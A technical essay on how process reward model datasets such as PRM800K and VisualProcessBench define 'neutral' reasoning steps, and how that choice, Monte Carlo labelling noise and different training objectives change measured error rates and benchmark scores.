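The progress definition doesn't explain why the division step in x² + x = 0 could get a 0, since that step brings the solver closer to an answer. The main text's phrase "subtly misleading" fits that case much better.

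Ratings of plans are also hard to explain. In the phase 1 solution, "Let's write out the first few multiples of 8" got 0, but "I think we should just plug in numbers and see what happens" got +1. Both plans are workable, and listing the multiples is arguably better. The labeller rated the first beside six alternatives and the second on its own, which may have affected the ratings.

The false statements labeled 0 don't fit any definition of a neutral step. Two solutions are far too few to estimate how common such mistakes are, especially since OpenAI chose one of them as an illustration. But a researcher who counts every neutral step as correct will include at least some false statements.

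### How later authors define neutral

Later authors have mostly adopted some version of the progress definition. Xia and colleagues define a neutral step as one that is correct but makes no progress, and treat their three categories as identical to PRM800K's. To test whether automatic graders can detect redundancy, they took 150 solutions with redundant steps from PRM800K's test set. If some of the steps labelled neutral (0) in those solutions are false, a grader could lose marks for recognising them as errors.

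Under the *VersaPRM* prompt for an AI labeller, a step can be OK because it is redundant or because it makes some progress without a decisive advance. The second reason also appears in OpenAI's instructions.

*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines neutral more narrowly. It introduces VisualProcessBench, a set of human step labels for problems with images, where a neutral step involves no reasoning or adds no information. A positive step only has to be correct. Annotators could skip questions they didn't understand, so they didn't have to use neutral to express that kind of doubt.

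*Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, documentation for the annotation tool Potato, describes a neutral step as one that neither advances nor harms the solution, such as a redundant read or a harmless restatement.

Lee and Hockenmaier follow the ambiguity definition instead. They describe neutral as a way to defer "the annotator's uncertainty in borderline cases", and list PRM800K as a dataset about validity alone. A reader relying on this description would expect a neutral step such as "Let's try n=3" to contain questionable math. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, also connects the three labels with whether a step is correct, not with whether the model is on the right path, and doesn't define neutral any further.

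These definitions imply different labels for two kinds of true but unhelpful lines. One kind restates the problem. The other continues a list after the pattern is already clear, such as 2⁹ = 512 late in a list of powers of 2.

| Definition of neutral | Restated problem | 2⁹ = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator is uncertain (Lee and Hockenmaier) | Positive | Positive |
| Correct but no progress (Xia and colleagues) | Neutral | Neutral |
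| No reasoning or no new information (Wang and colleagues) | Neutral | Positive |
| Neither advances nor harms (Potato) | Neutral | Neutral |

Wang and colleagues count the calculation as positive because it involves reasoning and gives a new number, even if the solver has no use for it. The share of neutral steps in VisualProcessBench therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the share in PRM800K.

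Some authors combine the definitions. *PRM (Process Reward Model) training data*, devxpy's labelling guide for agricultural advice, defines neutral steps as correct but making no progress, then adds the misleading steps and poor suggestions from the main text. The guide also labels off-topic asides neutral, although OpenAI's labellers had to mark them Bad. Merging the definitions seems riskier in farming advice than in math, because a farmer might act on a misleading remark that has the same label as a harmless restatement.

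Other schemes give progress priority over validity. In *ATTNPO* (2026), a method for making models' reasoning more efficient, an AI labeller sorts the steps of solutions with correct answers into necessary, redundant and uncertain. A false step that makes no effective progress counts as redundant, as does a true step that repeats earlier work. "Uncertain" refers to steps that mix necessary and redundant content, not to the labeller's doubts.

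In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) use only two labels. They ask an AI judge whether a possible next step makes meaningful progress, and use the answers to steer a model towards steps that do. A correct restatement would presumably get the same label as a mistake that makes no progress. The labels may be good enough for steering, but nobody could calculate an error rate from them.

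A label of 0 can mean either that an annotator chose neutral or that nobody judged the step. By default, the annotation tool Potato doesn't offer a neutral label and stores 0 for unmarked steps. If a researcher turns on the neutral option, Potato stores 0 for neutral and null for unmarked steps. A reader needs to know which setting produced a file to interpret its 0s.

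## Neutral as no change in the chance of success

Software can label the steps of a solution without anyone reading it. It stops the solution after a step, has a language model finish it many times, and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. The step gets a + if the success rate is higher than it was before the step, a − if it is lower, and an = if it hasn't changed. The = label looks like an automatic version of neutral, since restating a problem shouldn't change anyone's chance of solving it.

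In practice, = and neutral are often assigned to different steps, partly by chance and partly because a false step can leave the success rate unchanged.

### Value and advantage

Wang and colleagues tried this scheme when they trained VisualPRM, their PRM for problems with images. They sampled 16 continuations from each step and defined the value of step $i$ as

$$mc_i = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{\text{continuations sampled}}$$

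The letters $mc$ stand for Monte Carlo, which means estimating a quantity by random sampling. A value-based label uses only $mc_i$ and is + if $mc_i > 0$ and − if every continuation fails. An advantage-based label uses the change from the previous step, $mc_i - mc_{i-1}$, and is + if the value rose, = if it stayed the same and − if it fell.

Value-based labeling comes close to treating neutral steps as correct. A restatement and a decisive step both get a + as long as the generator sometimes solves the problem afterwards. Only the advantage-based scheme has a third label.

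To turn labels into scores, Wang and colleagues weighted + as 1 and − as 0 in the value-based scheme, and + as 1, = as 0 and − as −1 in the advantage-based scheme. The step score is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the PRM assigns to the labels. With advantage-based labels, the score is the probability of + minus the probability of −. It is therefore 0 both when the PRM assigns all the probability to = and when it splits the probability evenly between + and −.

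These labels need no human graders, but they take a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues labelled about 2 million steps using 16 continuations each, or some 32 million attempts to finish a solution.

### How often a tie is an accident

Suppose 10 of 16 continuations succeed before a step, for a value of 0.625. If 10 succeed after it, the step gets an =. If 11 succeed, the value is 0.6875 and the step gets a +, so a single continuation decides the label. The standard error of one such estimate is

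$$\sqrt{\frac{0.625 \times 0.375}{16}} \approx 0.12,$$

about twice the 0.0625 that one extra success adds. The change between two independent estimates is noisier still, with a standard error of about 0.17.

If a restatement leaves the true chance of success at 0.625, the two counts will match only 14% of the time. The step will get a + about 43% of the time and a − equally often. If a useful step raises the true chance to 0.75, the counts will still match 11% of the time, so an = is almost as likely after a useful step as after a restatement.

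Sampling more continuations makes exact ties rarer. With 500 continuations before and after the restatement, the counts would match about 3% of the time. A usable = label needs a margin, such as treating any change smaller than 0.05 as no change, and enough continuations to measure changes of that size. Wang and colleagues describe = as a "comparable" situation but give no margin, and they count any rise as an improvement.

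Ties are common when the generator almost always succeeds or almost always fails. If its true chance of success is 0.99 before and after a step, the counts match 74% of the time. On an easy problem, several useful steps in a row can get the label = because the generator would have solved the problem anyway.

The value-based rule is less sensitive to sampling error. If the generator has a 20% chance of success after a step, there is a 97% chance that at least one of its 16 continuations will succeed. The rule becomes unreliable only when the generator's chance of success is near zero. At a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one successful continuation falls to 56%.

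In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, filler changes the count. The task is to find the date in a scanned letter, and after the solution's five steps, 1, 3, 2, 9 and 0 of the 16 continuations succeed, respectively. The second step, a generic plan to look for a date, would get a + because the count rises from 1 to 3. The third step is only the words "Steps broken down:" and would get a −, the same label as a mistake, because the count falls from 3 to 2. A human grader would almost certainly have marked it neutral.

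### VisualPRM's comparison

Wang and colleagues trained a PRM on each kind of label and tested both in two ways. In best-of-8, the PRM chose among eight solutions to each problem by InternVL2.5-8B, a small model that accepts images, on seven sets of problems. In the other test, the PRM classified steps as correct or incorrect on VisualProcessBench, their set of human-labeled steps. The score is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. F1 combines the share of such steps that the PRM finds with the share of its identifications that are right.

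| Training labels | Best-of-8, average step score | Best-of-8, lowest step score | Best-of-8, highest step score | Step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage-based | 37.4% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 55.0 |
| Value-based | 41.1% | 40.4% | 35.9% | 62.0 |
| Random guessing | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% | 50.0 |

Value-based labels did better except when solutions were chosen by their highest step score, which is a poor way to judge a solution anyway. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the automatic labels, which makes it hard to tell whether a step raised or lowered the expected accuracy, and the arithmetic above supports their explanation.

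Noise may not be the whole explanation, though. The step test measures how well a PRM identifies correct steps, but a PRM trained to recognize progress estimates how much a step changes the chance of success. If a correct step leaves that chance unchanged, the PRM could accurately rate it as neutral and still be marked wrong.

The weights also discard the size of each change. Suppose a solution's value starts at 0.5, rises to 0.5625 and then 0.625, and falls to 0 after a fatal mistake. The labels are +, + and −, so a PRM that predicted them perfectly would give the solution an average score of one third. If the generator never recovers, every later step goes from 0 to 0 and gets an =. A flawless solution to an easy problem, with a value of 1 throughout, would get = at every step and average 0, lower than the failed solution's score.

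Making the value-based rule stricter lowered performance in two studies. When Wang and colleagues counted a step as correct only if its value was above 0.25, instead of above 0, the best-of-8 result fell from 41.1% to 40.0%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, also got worse results as they raised the threshold, using text-only math with eight continuations per step. A likely reason is that many correct steps on hard problems have low success rates, so a stricter rule marks them as errors.

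### Where human and automatic labels part

Sampling error would disappear with unlimited continuations. The table shows what would be left, assuming that the software knew each success rate exactly.

| Step | Human label | Value-based | Advantage-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| True restatement of a problem the generator sometimes solves | Neutral | + | = |
| True restatement of a problem the generator never solves | Neutral | − | = |
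| Correct, useful step that the generator can't build on | Positive | − | − |
| False step that the generator always repairs | Negative | + | = |

The advantage-based scheme handles restatements well in principle, provided the restatement doesn't raise the generator's chance of success. It does worse on the other two kinds of step.

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, give a simple example of correct steps from which a generator rarely reaches the right answer. They asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to work out 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y for numbers below 100,000. It got the multiplications right 80% and 98% of the time, but the final sum only 42% of the time. When they sampled continuations from the first two steps, only 5–7% reached the right answer, apparently because they sampled from solutions whose final answer was wrong.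 The multiplications were mostly correct, but the model kept failing at the same addition. Grading steps by their continuations wrongly flagged 86% of the correct steps.

The opposite mistake occurs when a generator repairs its own errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a solution that factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on value-based labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. Xie and colleagues then used a language model to find continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step being labeled, and counted those as failures. A PRM trained on the revised labels scored the same step 42.6.

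With advantage-based labels, an error that the generator always repairs gets an =, the same label as a harmless restatement. Human graders would label the error −1 and the restatement 0. This mismatch should become more common as generators get better at checking their own work, since they will recover from more of their errors.

Xie and colleagues also compared value-based labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Across seven generators, the two matched on 61–67% of steps. Discounting self-corrections raised this to 67–71%, depending on the generator and the model doing the checking. A larger sampling budget did not eliminate the disagreement, so most of it probably arises because the two kinds of label measure different things. Some may also come from neutral steps, which don't fit a comparison with only two categories.

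The mismatch also appears in models trained on the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on PRM800K's human labels and another on a larger set of value-based labels. The PRM trained on human labels was better at finding the earliest error on ProcessBench (F1 of 56.5 versus 40.1), but the other was slightly better in best-of-8 (65.9% versus 64.9%). The two datasets contain different solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole difference. Still, the reversal makes sense, because value-based labels count a step as good if it leads to the right answer, and best-of-8 is scored only on the answer.

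The gap was widest on solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step. For 259 such solutions to olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on PRM800K found the error 28.2% of the time. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier public set of labels made from continuations, found it 1.2% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions, about 40% of the data, on which the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes automatic step labels as sometimes worse than human ones, and recommends the same kind of filtering.

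### Information gain on PRM800K

Ton and colleagues proposed measuring a step's contribution without sampling continuations. They trained a second model to predict the correct final answer from an unfinished solution, then measured how much each step raised its confidence. If $Y$ is the correct answer and $X_j$ is the solution up to step $j$, the information gain of step $j$ is

$$\log p(Y \mid X_j) - \log p(Y \mid X_{j-1}).$$

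A neutral step should have a gain of about zero. Ton and colleagues tested this on PRM800K's human labels, and compared the result with an ORM's average estimate that the final answer would be right:

| Human label | Average information gain | ORM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.168 | 0.744 |
| Neutral | −0.011 | 0.745 |
| Negative | 0.058 | 0.734 |

The neutral steps had an average gain of −0.011, almost exactly the zero expected under the progress definition. This means that the probability of each piece of the answer fell by about 1%, whereas a gain of 0.168 means that it rose by about 18%. In Ton and colleagues' theory the average gain can't be negative, so −0.011 is best read as zero with some estimation error. The ORM barely distinguished the three labels.

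Negative steps had a higher average information gain than neutral ones, which is a problem for using information gain to detect errors. This is less surprising given what the labels cover, because a solver who factors 200,000 incorrectly into 2s and 5s still reveals more about the answer than one who repeats the question. The predictor may also have been too weak to detect some errors, since Ton and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

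Ton and colleagues then tested whether information gain could distinguish incorrect steps from correct ones, leaving out the neutral steps "to avoid ambiguity". Information gain was right 74% of the time, against 69% for the ORM. It flagged more of the negative steps (84% against 55%) but also wrongly flagged more of the positive ones (37% against 18%). If they had kept the neutral steps and counted them as correct, the method would probably have done considerably worse, because neutral steps had the lowest average gain.

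### Correct steps and helpful steps

An older experiment, in Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared two sets of labels for steps in the Game of 24. One set accepted any step with correct arithmetic and legal use of the numbers. The other also required the step to lie on a path to 24. Starting from 4, 5, 6 and 7, for example, the step 4 + 5 = 9 is correct and legal but can't lead to 24, so only the first set accepts it. The two sets agreed on only 56.9% of steps.

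Yu and colleagues trained a PRM on each set and used it to steer the generator, which proposed 20 steps at a time and kept the one the PRM scored highest. The PRM trained on correctness alone solved 6.0% of the puzzles, fewer than the 11% that the generator solved without help. The PRM trained on helpfulness solved 72.7%. When the PRMs instead chose among 20 finished solutions, their success rates were nearly the same, at 60.3% to 61.7%. A finished solution with legal steps either ends at 24 or doesn't, so a helpfulness label adds little.

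A third model learned only from whether each finished solution was right, and the generator solved 76.7% of the puzzles when this model steered it. Yu and colleagues show that this kind of training teaches a model to estimate the chance of success from an unfinished solution. This training is therefore another way to get a step's value, without sampling continuations from every step.

These results provide little evidence about neutral steps, because an unhelpful step in the Game of 24 usually makes it impossible to reach 24. For example, the chance of success drops to zero after 4 + 5 = 9, so an advantage-based label would be negative.

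Yu and colleagues' other test, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, used a label much closer to neutral. They had GPT-4 mark each step as correct, incorrect or unnecessary, where "unnecessary" meant logically valid but no help. They trained one PRM to treat unnecessary steps as correct and another to treat them as errors. The two PRMs' training labels differed on only 1.4% of steps, yet treating unnecessary steps as errors gave better results. When the generator proposed 100 steps at a time and kept the best 25, accuracy was 74.9% with unnecessary steps treated as errors and 72.1% with them treated as correct. When the PRMs chose among 100 finished solutions, the figures were 71.4% and 70.8%.

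That is a surprisingly large effect for so few labels, and it may not be reliable. GPT-4 agreed with human graders only 86–87% of the time on a small sample, so labelling mistakes probably outnumbered the unnecessary steps. Yu and colleagues repeated the searches three times, but the differences could still partly reflect chance in a single training run.

Several newer methods use value and progress together. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes DuaShepherd, which has separate outputs for a step's correctness and its chance of leading to the right answer, and does better than a value-based model alone. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses process advantage verifiers as a baseline. These add a measure of progress to a step's value, based on the change in a second model's success rate.

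*PRInTS* (2025), a method for models that search for information, keeps each step's change in success rate as a number. It also trains on pairs of steps, treating the one with the larger gain as better. It therefore needs no neutral (=) label, but when two steps have nearly equal gains, sampling error can still reverse their order.

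## How the treatment of neutral steps changes measured error rates

An error rate calculated from human labels depends on which of three treatments the neutral steps get. Neutral-as-correct merges neutral steps with positive ones, so only negative steps are errors. Neutral-as-error merges them with negative ones. Neutral-excluded drops them before computing anything. If a dataset has $p$ positive, $z$ neutral and $n$ negative steps, the three error rates, in that order, are

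$$\frac{n}{p+z+n}, \qquad \frac{n+z}{p+z+n}, \qquad \frac{n}{p+n}.$$

VisualProcessBench, a set of human step labels for problems with images, is well suited to testing different ways of treating neutral steps, because its annotators labelled every step and Wang and colleagues published a count for each label.

### The design of VisualProcessBench

The benchmark has 2,866 solutions to questions from five existing test sets, mostly in mathematics. GPT-4o wrote 870 of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 865, QvQ-72B-Preview 825 and InternVL2.5-78B 306. (The paper's text also names Gemini 2.0 Flash, but these four counts already add up to 2,866.)

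Thirteen people, all with at least a university degree, labelled the solutions in three days and were paid about $37 each per day. They saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the steps. Each person labelled an average of about 690 steps per day, or one about every 42 seconds if they worked eight hours a day, which isn't long to judge a step in a geometry problem with a diagram. The researchers divided the work into ten parts, reviewed about 10% of each part themselves, and sent a part back if they found mistakes.

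PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first negative step. Wang and colleagues had theirs continue to the end, because newer models sometimes correct their own mistakes, and a test limited to finding the first error could misjudge such solutions.

One of their sample solutions illustrates the difference. The task is to arrange the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 into a pair of two-digit numbers with the largest possible sum. The solver chooses 54 and 32, adds them correctly and answers 86, although 52 + 43 = 95 is larger. The annotator marked three of the five steps incorrect but the addition correct, for an error rate of 60%. First-error labelling would count the addition as incorrect too, raising the rate to 80%.

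The label on the same solution's second step is debatable. The annotator marked the step incorrect, but it only advises putting the largest digits in the tens places, which is how to get 95. The solver's mistake was not following this advice. Some of the benchmark's other "incorrect" labels may be just as harsh, and no treatment of neutral steps would correct for that.

### Three error rates from the same labels

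Of the 26,950 steps, the annotators marked 16,585 correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral. Without the neutral steps, 24,276 remain.

| Treatment | Errors | Steps counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral-as-correct | 7,691 | 26,950 | 28.5% |
| Neutral-excluded | 7,691 | 24,276 | 31.7% |
| Neutral-as-error | 7,691 + 2,674 = 10,365 | 26,950 | 38.5% |

The highest rate is about a third above the lowest, even though both come from the same labels. If the steps were independent, the standard error of the 28.5% rate would be about 0.3 points, and even a few times that would be small compared with the ten-point gap between the rates.

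Counting neutral steps as errors rather than as correct always raises the error rate by the share of steps that are neutral, which is 9.9% here. The difference is about five percentage points in AgentProcessBench, but only 1.4 points in the GSM8K labels that Yu and colleagues got from GPT-4.

Excluding neutral steps always gives a rate between the other two, or equal to one of them. Using that rate as an estimate for all steps still requires assuming that neutral steps are wrong as often as the rest. If 31.7% of the neutral steps were errors, that would add about 847 errors to the 7,691, and 8,538 out of 26,950 is again 31.7%. This assumption is strange because, by the benchmark's definition, neutral steps contain no reasoning or add no information.

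The 31.7% is better read as the error rate among steps where the solver does something. For the share of all steps that contain a mistake, 28.5% is the better figure. The 38.5% is the share of steps that are either wrong or empty, so calling it an error rate is misleading.

The treatment of neutral steps matters more for better generators. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 2% of its steps and another 10% are neutral. Its error rate is 2% if neutral steps count as correct, 2.2% if they are excluded and 12% if they count as errors. In the last case, five-sixths of the counted errors are neutral steps such as "Let's look at the diagram."

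It can also change which of two models looks better. Here is a made-up example:

| | Terse model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| Negative steps | 10% | 8% |
| Neutral steps | 5% | 15% |
| Error rate, neutral-as-correct | 10% | 8% |
| Error rate, neutral-excluded | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| Error rate, neutral-as-error | 15% | 23% |

The wordy model makes fewer mistakes per step, but it looks much worse if neutral steps count as errors. Real models differ in this way too. For example, Xia and colleagues found restatements in Abel's solutions.

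When neutral steps count as correct, filler also distorts the comparison, because it adds steps without adding errors. A model with one mistake in five steps has an error rate of 20%, but adding five lines of encouragement would lower it to 10%. Excluding neutral steps avoids this distortion, so the rate would stay at 20%.

### From steps to solutions

A single neutral step can determine whether a solution counts as error-free. One sample solution in VisualProcessBench answers a multiple-choice question about what lines form when they meet to enclose an area. In the first step, the solver says they will go through the terms and their definitions, and the annotator marked this step neutral. The annotator marked the other six steps correct, including the final answer, "shape". If neutral steps are counted as errors, one of the seven steps is wrong and the solution is no longer error-free.

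How many solutions contain a neutral step? The average solution has 9.4 steps. If each step had an independent 9.92% chance of being neutral, the share of solutions with at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0992)^{9.4} \approx 0.626,$$

or roughly 62%. So a treatment that affects one step in ten could affect well over half of all solutions.

But steps in the same solution aren't independent. The same calculation for incorrect steps gives $(1 - 0.285)^{9.4} \approx 0.04$, so only 4% of solutions would have none. GPT-4o's scores on the five source test sets range from 31% to 71%. Some of those right answers will have faulty working, but surely not nearly all of them. Incorrect steps must therefore be concentrated in some of the solutions, and neutral steps may be too.

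Clustering lowers the 62% because the number of neutral steps is fixed. If $k$ is the average number of neutral steps in the solutions that have any, the share of solutions affected is

$$\frac{2{,}674}{2{,}866 \times k} \approx \frac{0.93}{k}.$$

If steps are neutral independently of one another, affected solutions have an average of about 1.5 neutral steps each ($k \approx 1.5$). If the average is two, 47% of solutions are affected, and if it is three, 31% are.

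Some clustering is likely for two reasons. First, solutions vary a lot in length, and long ones have more room for filler. The median solution has 193 words, but a quarter have 552 or more. Wang and colleagues also report that solutions with about 7 or about 13 steps are especially common. If 60% had 7 steps and 40% had 13, the average would still be 9.4, but the share with a neutral step would fall slightly, to 61%. Second, solutions differ in style, which could have a larger effect. A model with a wordy style may write several filler lines in one solution, while a terse model may write none.

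The share of affected solutions could also be higher if models usually write one opening line such as "To solve this, let's follow these steps" and then start solving. Most affected solutions would then have only one neutral step, and $k$ would be close to 1. In the extreme case, 93% of solutions would have exactly one. The paper's totals don't show which pattern is right, but the labels are public, so anyone could count the affected solutions directly.

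### Where the first error falls

Some tests require finding the first error in a solution. Graders labeled the first three steps of the solution about 20! and 200,000 as 0, 0 and −1. The first error is the third step if neutral steps count as correct, but it is the first step if they count as errors, even though that step only restates the goal.

Suppose a PRM accepts the first two lines and flags the third, where the solver gets a factorisation wrong. The PRM has found the mistake, but a test that counts neutral steps as errors would mark it wrong. The same test would mark a PRM correct if it flagged the earlier, neutral restatement.

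When neutral steps are excluded, the position of the first error depends on how the remaining steps are numbered. If the researcher keeps the original numbering, the first error is still step 3, but if the researcher renumbers the remaining steps, the false factorisation becomes step 1 of 1. A study that reports the average position of the first error should therefore specify both how it treats neutral steps and how it numbers the steps.

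First-error labelling makes the effect much larger, because every step after the first error also counts as incorrect. The solution about enclosed shapes opens with a harmless introduction, which is labelled neutral. If neutral steps count as errors, this line becomes the first error, and the six correct steps after it count as errors too. The solution's error rate is therefore 0% under neutral-as-correct and 100% under neutral-as-error.

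Counting neutral steps as errors could also change how the error rate appears to develop over a solution. Wang and colleagues found that errors are less common in the first three steps and then become more common, and they suggest this is because longer solutions belong to harder problems. If neutral steps are mostly openings, counting them as errors would raise the rate most in the first few positions, and could flatten or even reverse the pattern. Models would then seem to struggle to begin a problem when they are only introducing it.

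### What PRM800K's table leaves open

PRM800K is the better-known dataset, but its published figures are harder to interpret. Lightman and colleagues report that 58.6% of steps were correct in phase 1, 74.1% in phase 2 and 73.1% overall, but they don't explain how they counted neutral steps. The table's caption mentions only positive and negative steps, which suggests that they either merged the neutral steps into one of those groups or excluded them.

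Subtracting 73.1% from 100% gives the share of negative steps, 26.9%, only if "correct" includes neutral. The next table gives the share of negative labels under each reading of "correct", assuming for illustration that 10% of all labels are neutral.

| How the 73.1% was counted | Negative labels |
|---|---|
| Positive and neutral steps, out of all steps | 26.9% |
| Positive steps, out of positive and negative steps | 24.2% |
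| Positive steps, out of all steps | 16.9% |

The paper's figures give a rough lower limit on the share of negative labels. Only 14.2% of the solutions reach the correct answer, so about 64,000 of the 75,000 used in training don't. If the labellers found a mistake in every solution with a wrong answer, each of those has at least one negative label. That makes at least about 64,000 negative labels out of 800,000, or 8%. The true share is therefore between about 8% and 26.9%.

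The 15.5-point gap between the phases is also ambiguous, because phase 1 contains long runs of neutral steps. If "correct" means only positive, these runs lower phase 1's figure, and part of the gap comes from stalling rather than mistakes. If "correct" includes neutral, the runs raise the figure, and the whole gap comes from mistakes.

The one phase 1 solution with 35 ratings, about two-digit numbers that leave a remainder of 2, has 14 positive, 13 neutral and 8 negative labels. Its share of correct steps is 77% if neutral steps count as correct, 64% if they are excluded and 40% if they count as errors. The published 58.6% lies between the last two figures, but one solution isn't enough to determine how the researchers counted neutral steps.

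Neither the paper nor the dataset's documentation gives the numbers of +1, 0 and −1 labels. The released files contain every rating, however, so a short script could count them. The files also distinguish the phases, since phase 1 solutions have no generation number. Whoever writes the script has to make a few choices:

- The raw release still includes the quality-control questions and unfinished tasks. Leaving them in would count some solutions many times, because every labeller graded the same screening questions.
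- Many labels belong to alternative steps that were never part of the finished solution. Counting them describes the dataset, while leaving them out describes the solutions.

A researcher who reproduced the 58.6%, 74.1% and 73.1% figures with one of the three treatments would also learn which treatment Lightman and colleagues used.

### Why PRM800K can't give the generator's error rate

Even exact counts would not show how often the generator makes a mistake, partly because the researchers selected convincing wrong solutions. Nearly every solution with a wrong answer contains at least one mistake, so selecting them raises the measured error rate. Selecting for high PRM scores also favours solutions whose steps mostly look sound, which probably lowers the rate, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

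The stopping rule also makes the true error rate hard to measure. Suppose a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 4. The labeller rates three acceptable steps and one negative step, then stops, so the measured error rate is 25%. The labels would be the same whether the solver corrected the mistake and made no others, for a true rate of 10%, or got every later step wrong, for a true rate of 70%.

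If we leave out the alternatives, each wrong solution in phase 2 contributes exactly one negative label, however many mistakes it contains. The error rate across these solutions is therefore 1 divided by the average position of the first mistake. If solvers first go wrong at step 8 on average, the rate is 12.5%. This rate shows how long solutions stay sound on average, but it isn't the share of steps that are wrong.

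Counting neutral steps as errors causes a further problem, because labellers stopped at negative steps but continued past neutral ones. The data therefore include labels after some "errors" but not others. In a solution labelled 0, +1, +1, −1, the first "error" would be step 1, and the three labels after it exist only because the labeller didn't consider step 1 an error.

VisualProcessBench avoids the stopping problem, but its 28.5% isn't any one model's error rate either, because it combines solutions from four models and Wang and colleagues don't break the labels down by model. Its closeness to PRM800K's 26.9% therefore doesn't support any conclusion.

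The labelling method can affect the measured error rate more than the treatment of neutral steps does. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an error rate of 3.57% for the 3.17 million steps in a later version of the automatically labelled data behind VisualPRM. These labels are value-based, and such labels usually count neutral steps as correct, along with many incorrect ones. The solutions also come from different models and problems, so the contrast with 28.5% has several causes, and neutral steps can't account for most of it.

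### Benchmark scores without the neutral steps

VisualProcessBench is mainly a test for PRMs, and evaluations on it usually exclude neutral steps. Wang and colleagues leave them out when computing F1 scores, and papers from 2026 do the same. Li and colleagues have the PRM score every step and count a step as positive if its score reaches a threshold and negative otherwise, but they ignore the steps that people marked neutral. They choose the threshold that gives the best F1, so neutral steps don't affect that choice either.

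A reader could easily miss the exclusion of neutral steps in a second paper from the same group, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The caption above its results describes the overall score as covering "all annotated steps", but an appendix explains that the researchers ignored neutral labels. The scores therefore cover 24,276 of the 26,950 annotated steps.

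There is a good case for leaving neutral steps out of the test, which is meant to measure whether a PRM can find mistakes. A step like "Let's analyze the terms" is hard to judge as right or wrong, so counting neutral steps as positive or negative would reward some PRMs for agreeing with an arbitrary choice.

The drawback is that the score contains no information about what a PRM does with a tenth of the steps. Imagine two PRMs that both accept 75% of the correct steps and reject 55% of the incorrect ones. One also accepts every neutral step and the other rejects every neutral step. Using the benchmark's counts, their average F1 scores for the two classes would be:

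| Treatment in the test | Accepts all neutral steps | Rejects all neutral steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral-excluded | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Neutral-as-correct | 66.3 | 58.0 |
| Neutral-as-error | 58.0 | 70.5 |

These two PRMs get the same score on the published test, although they would differ by 8 to 13 points under the other treatments. Real PRMs are unlikely to be so extreme, but papers often report small differences. Li and colleagues, for example, reported a score of 65.5 with carefully chosen training examples and 62.9 with the same number of random ones. Differences in how the two PRMs handle neutral steps could plausibly be as large as that, and the published test would not show them.

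The omission matters particularly for the group's second paper. Its PRM, BetaPRM, predicts both a step's chance of leading to the right answer and how reliable that prediction is. In the benchmark test, it lowers the scores of steps whose predictions it rates as unreliable. Its F1 scores range from 0.6 points below to 1.2 points above those of an ordinary PRM, and Li and colleagues conclude that it detects errors about as well. That seems fair for steps with some content. But if BetaPRM often gives its predictions for filler low reliability, it could reject many more neutral steps than the ordinary PRM and still get the same F1.

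This matters when the PRM is used, because nobody removes the neutral steps beforehand. In both papers, the ordinary PRM chooses among 16 solutions by averaging the scores of all the steps in each solution, so an opening line that adds nothing counts as much as the line that solves the problem.

The missing figure is the share of the 2,674 neutral steps that the PRM accepts. Researchers could report it alongside the F1 score without collecting new labels, because the PRM already scores every step in the benchmark.

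## Training a reward model on three labels or on two

How a PRM scores a neutral step depends largely on what its makers did with the neutral labels before training. They can train the PRM to predict all three labels, as OpenAI did, or reduce the labels to two and train it to separate correct steps from incorrect ones. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-label version as the usual choice for PRMs that output a score directly. This version requires deciding before training what to do with neutral steps, and most later work on PRM800K doesn't report that decision.

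### The two objectives

Lightman and colleagues trained their large PRM to predict each label as if it were the next word of the text. After each step $t$, the PRM gives the probabilities $p_t^{+}$, $p_t^{0}$ and $p_t^{-}$ that the label is positive, neutral or negative. These add up to 1. If the labeller chose $y_t$, the cross-entropy loss for a solution with $T$ labelled steps is

$$L_3 = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t^{\,y_t}.$$

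The loss for a step depends only on the probability the PRM gave to the label the labeller chose. Suppose the PRM gives a step probabilities of 0.6 for positive, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for negative. The loss is 0.51 if the labeller chose positive, 1.20 if neutral and 2.30 if negative. Training adjusts the PRM to reduce the total loss, which raises the probabilities of the labels the labellers chose.

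The PRM makes one prediction per step, so *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) sets the loss to zero everywhere except at the last token of each step. It also divides the loss by the number of steps, so a long solution doesn't count for more than a short one.

A two-way PRM gives a single probability $q_t$ that step $t$ is correct. Each step needs a target $c_t$, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the loss is

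$$L_2 = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, c_t \log q_t + (1-c_t)\log(1-q_t) \,\big].$$

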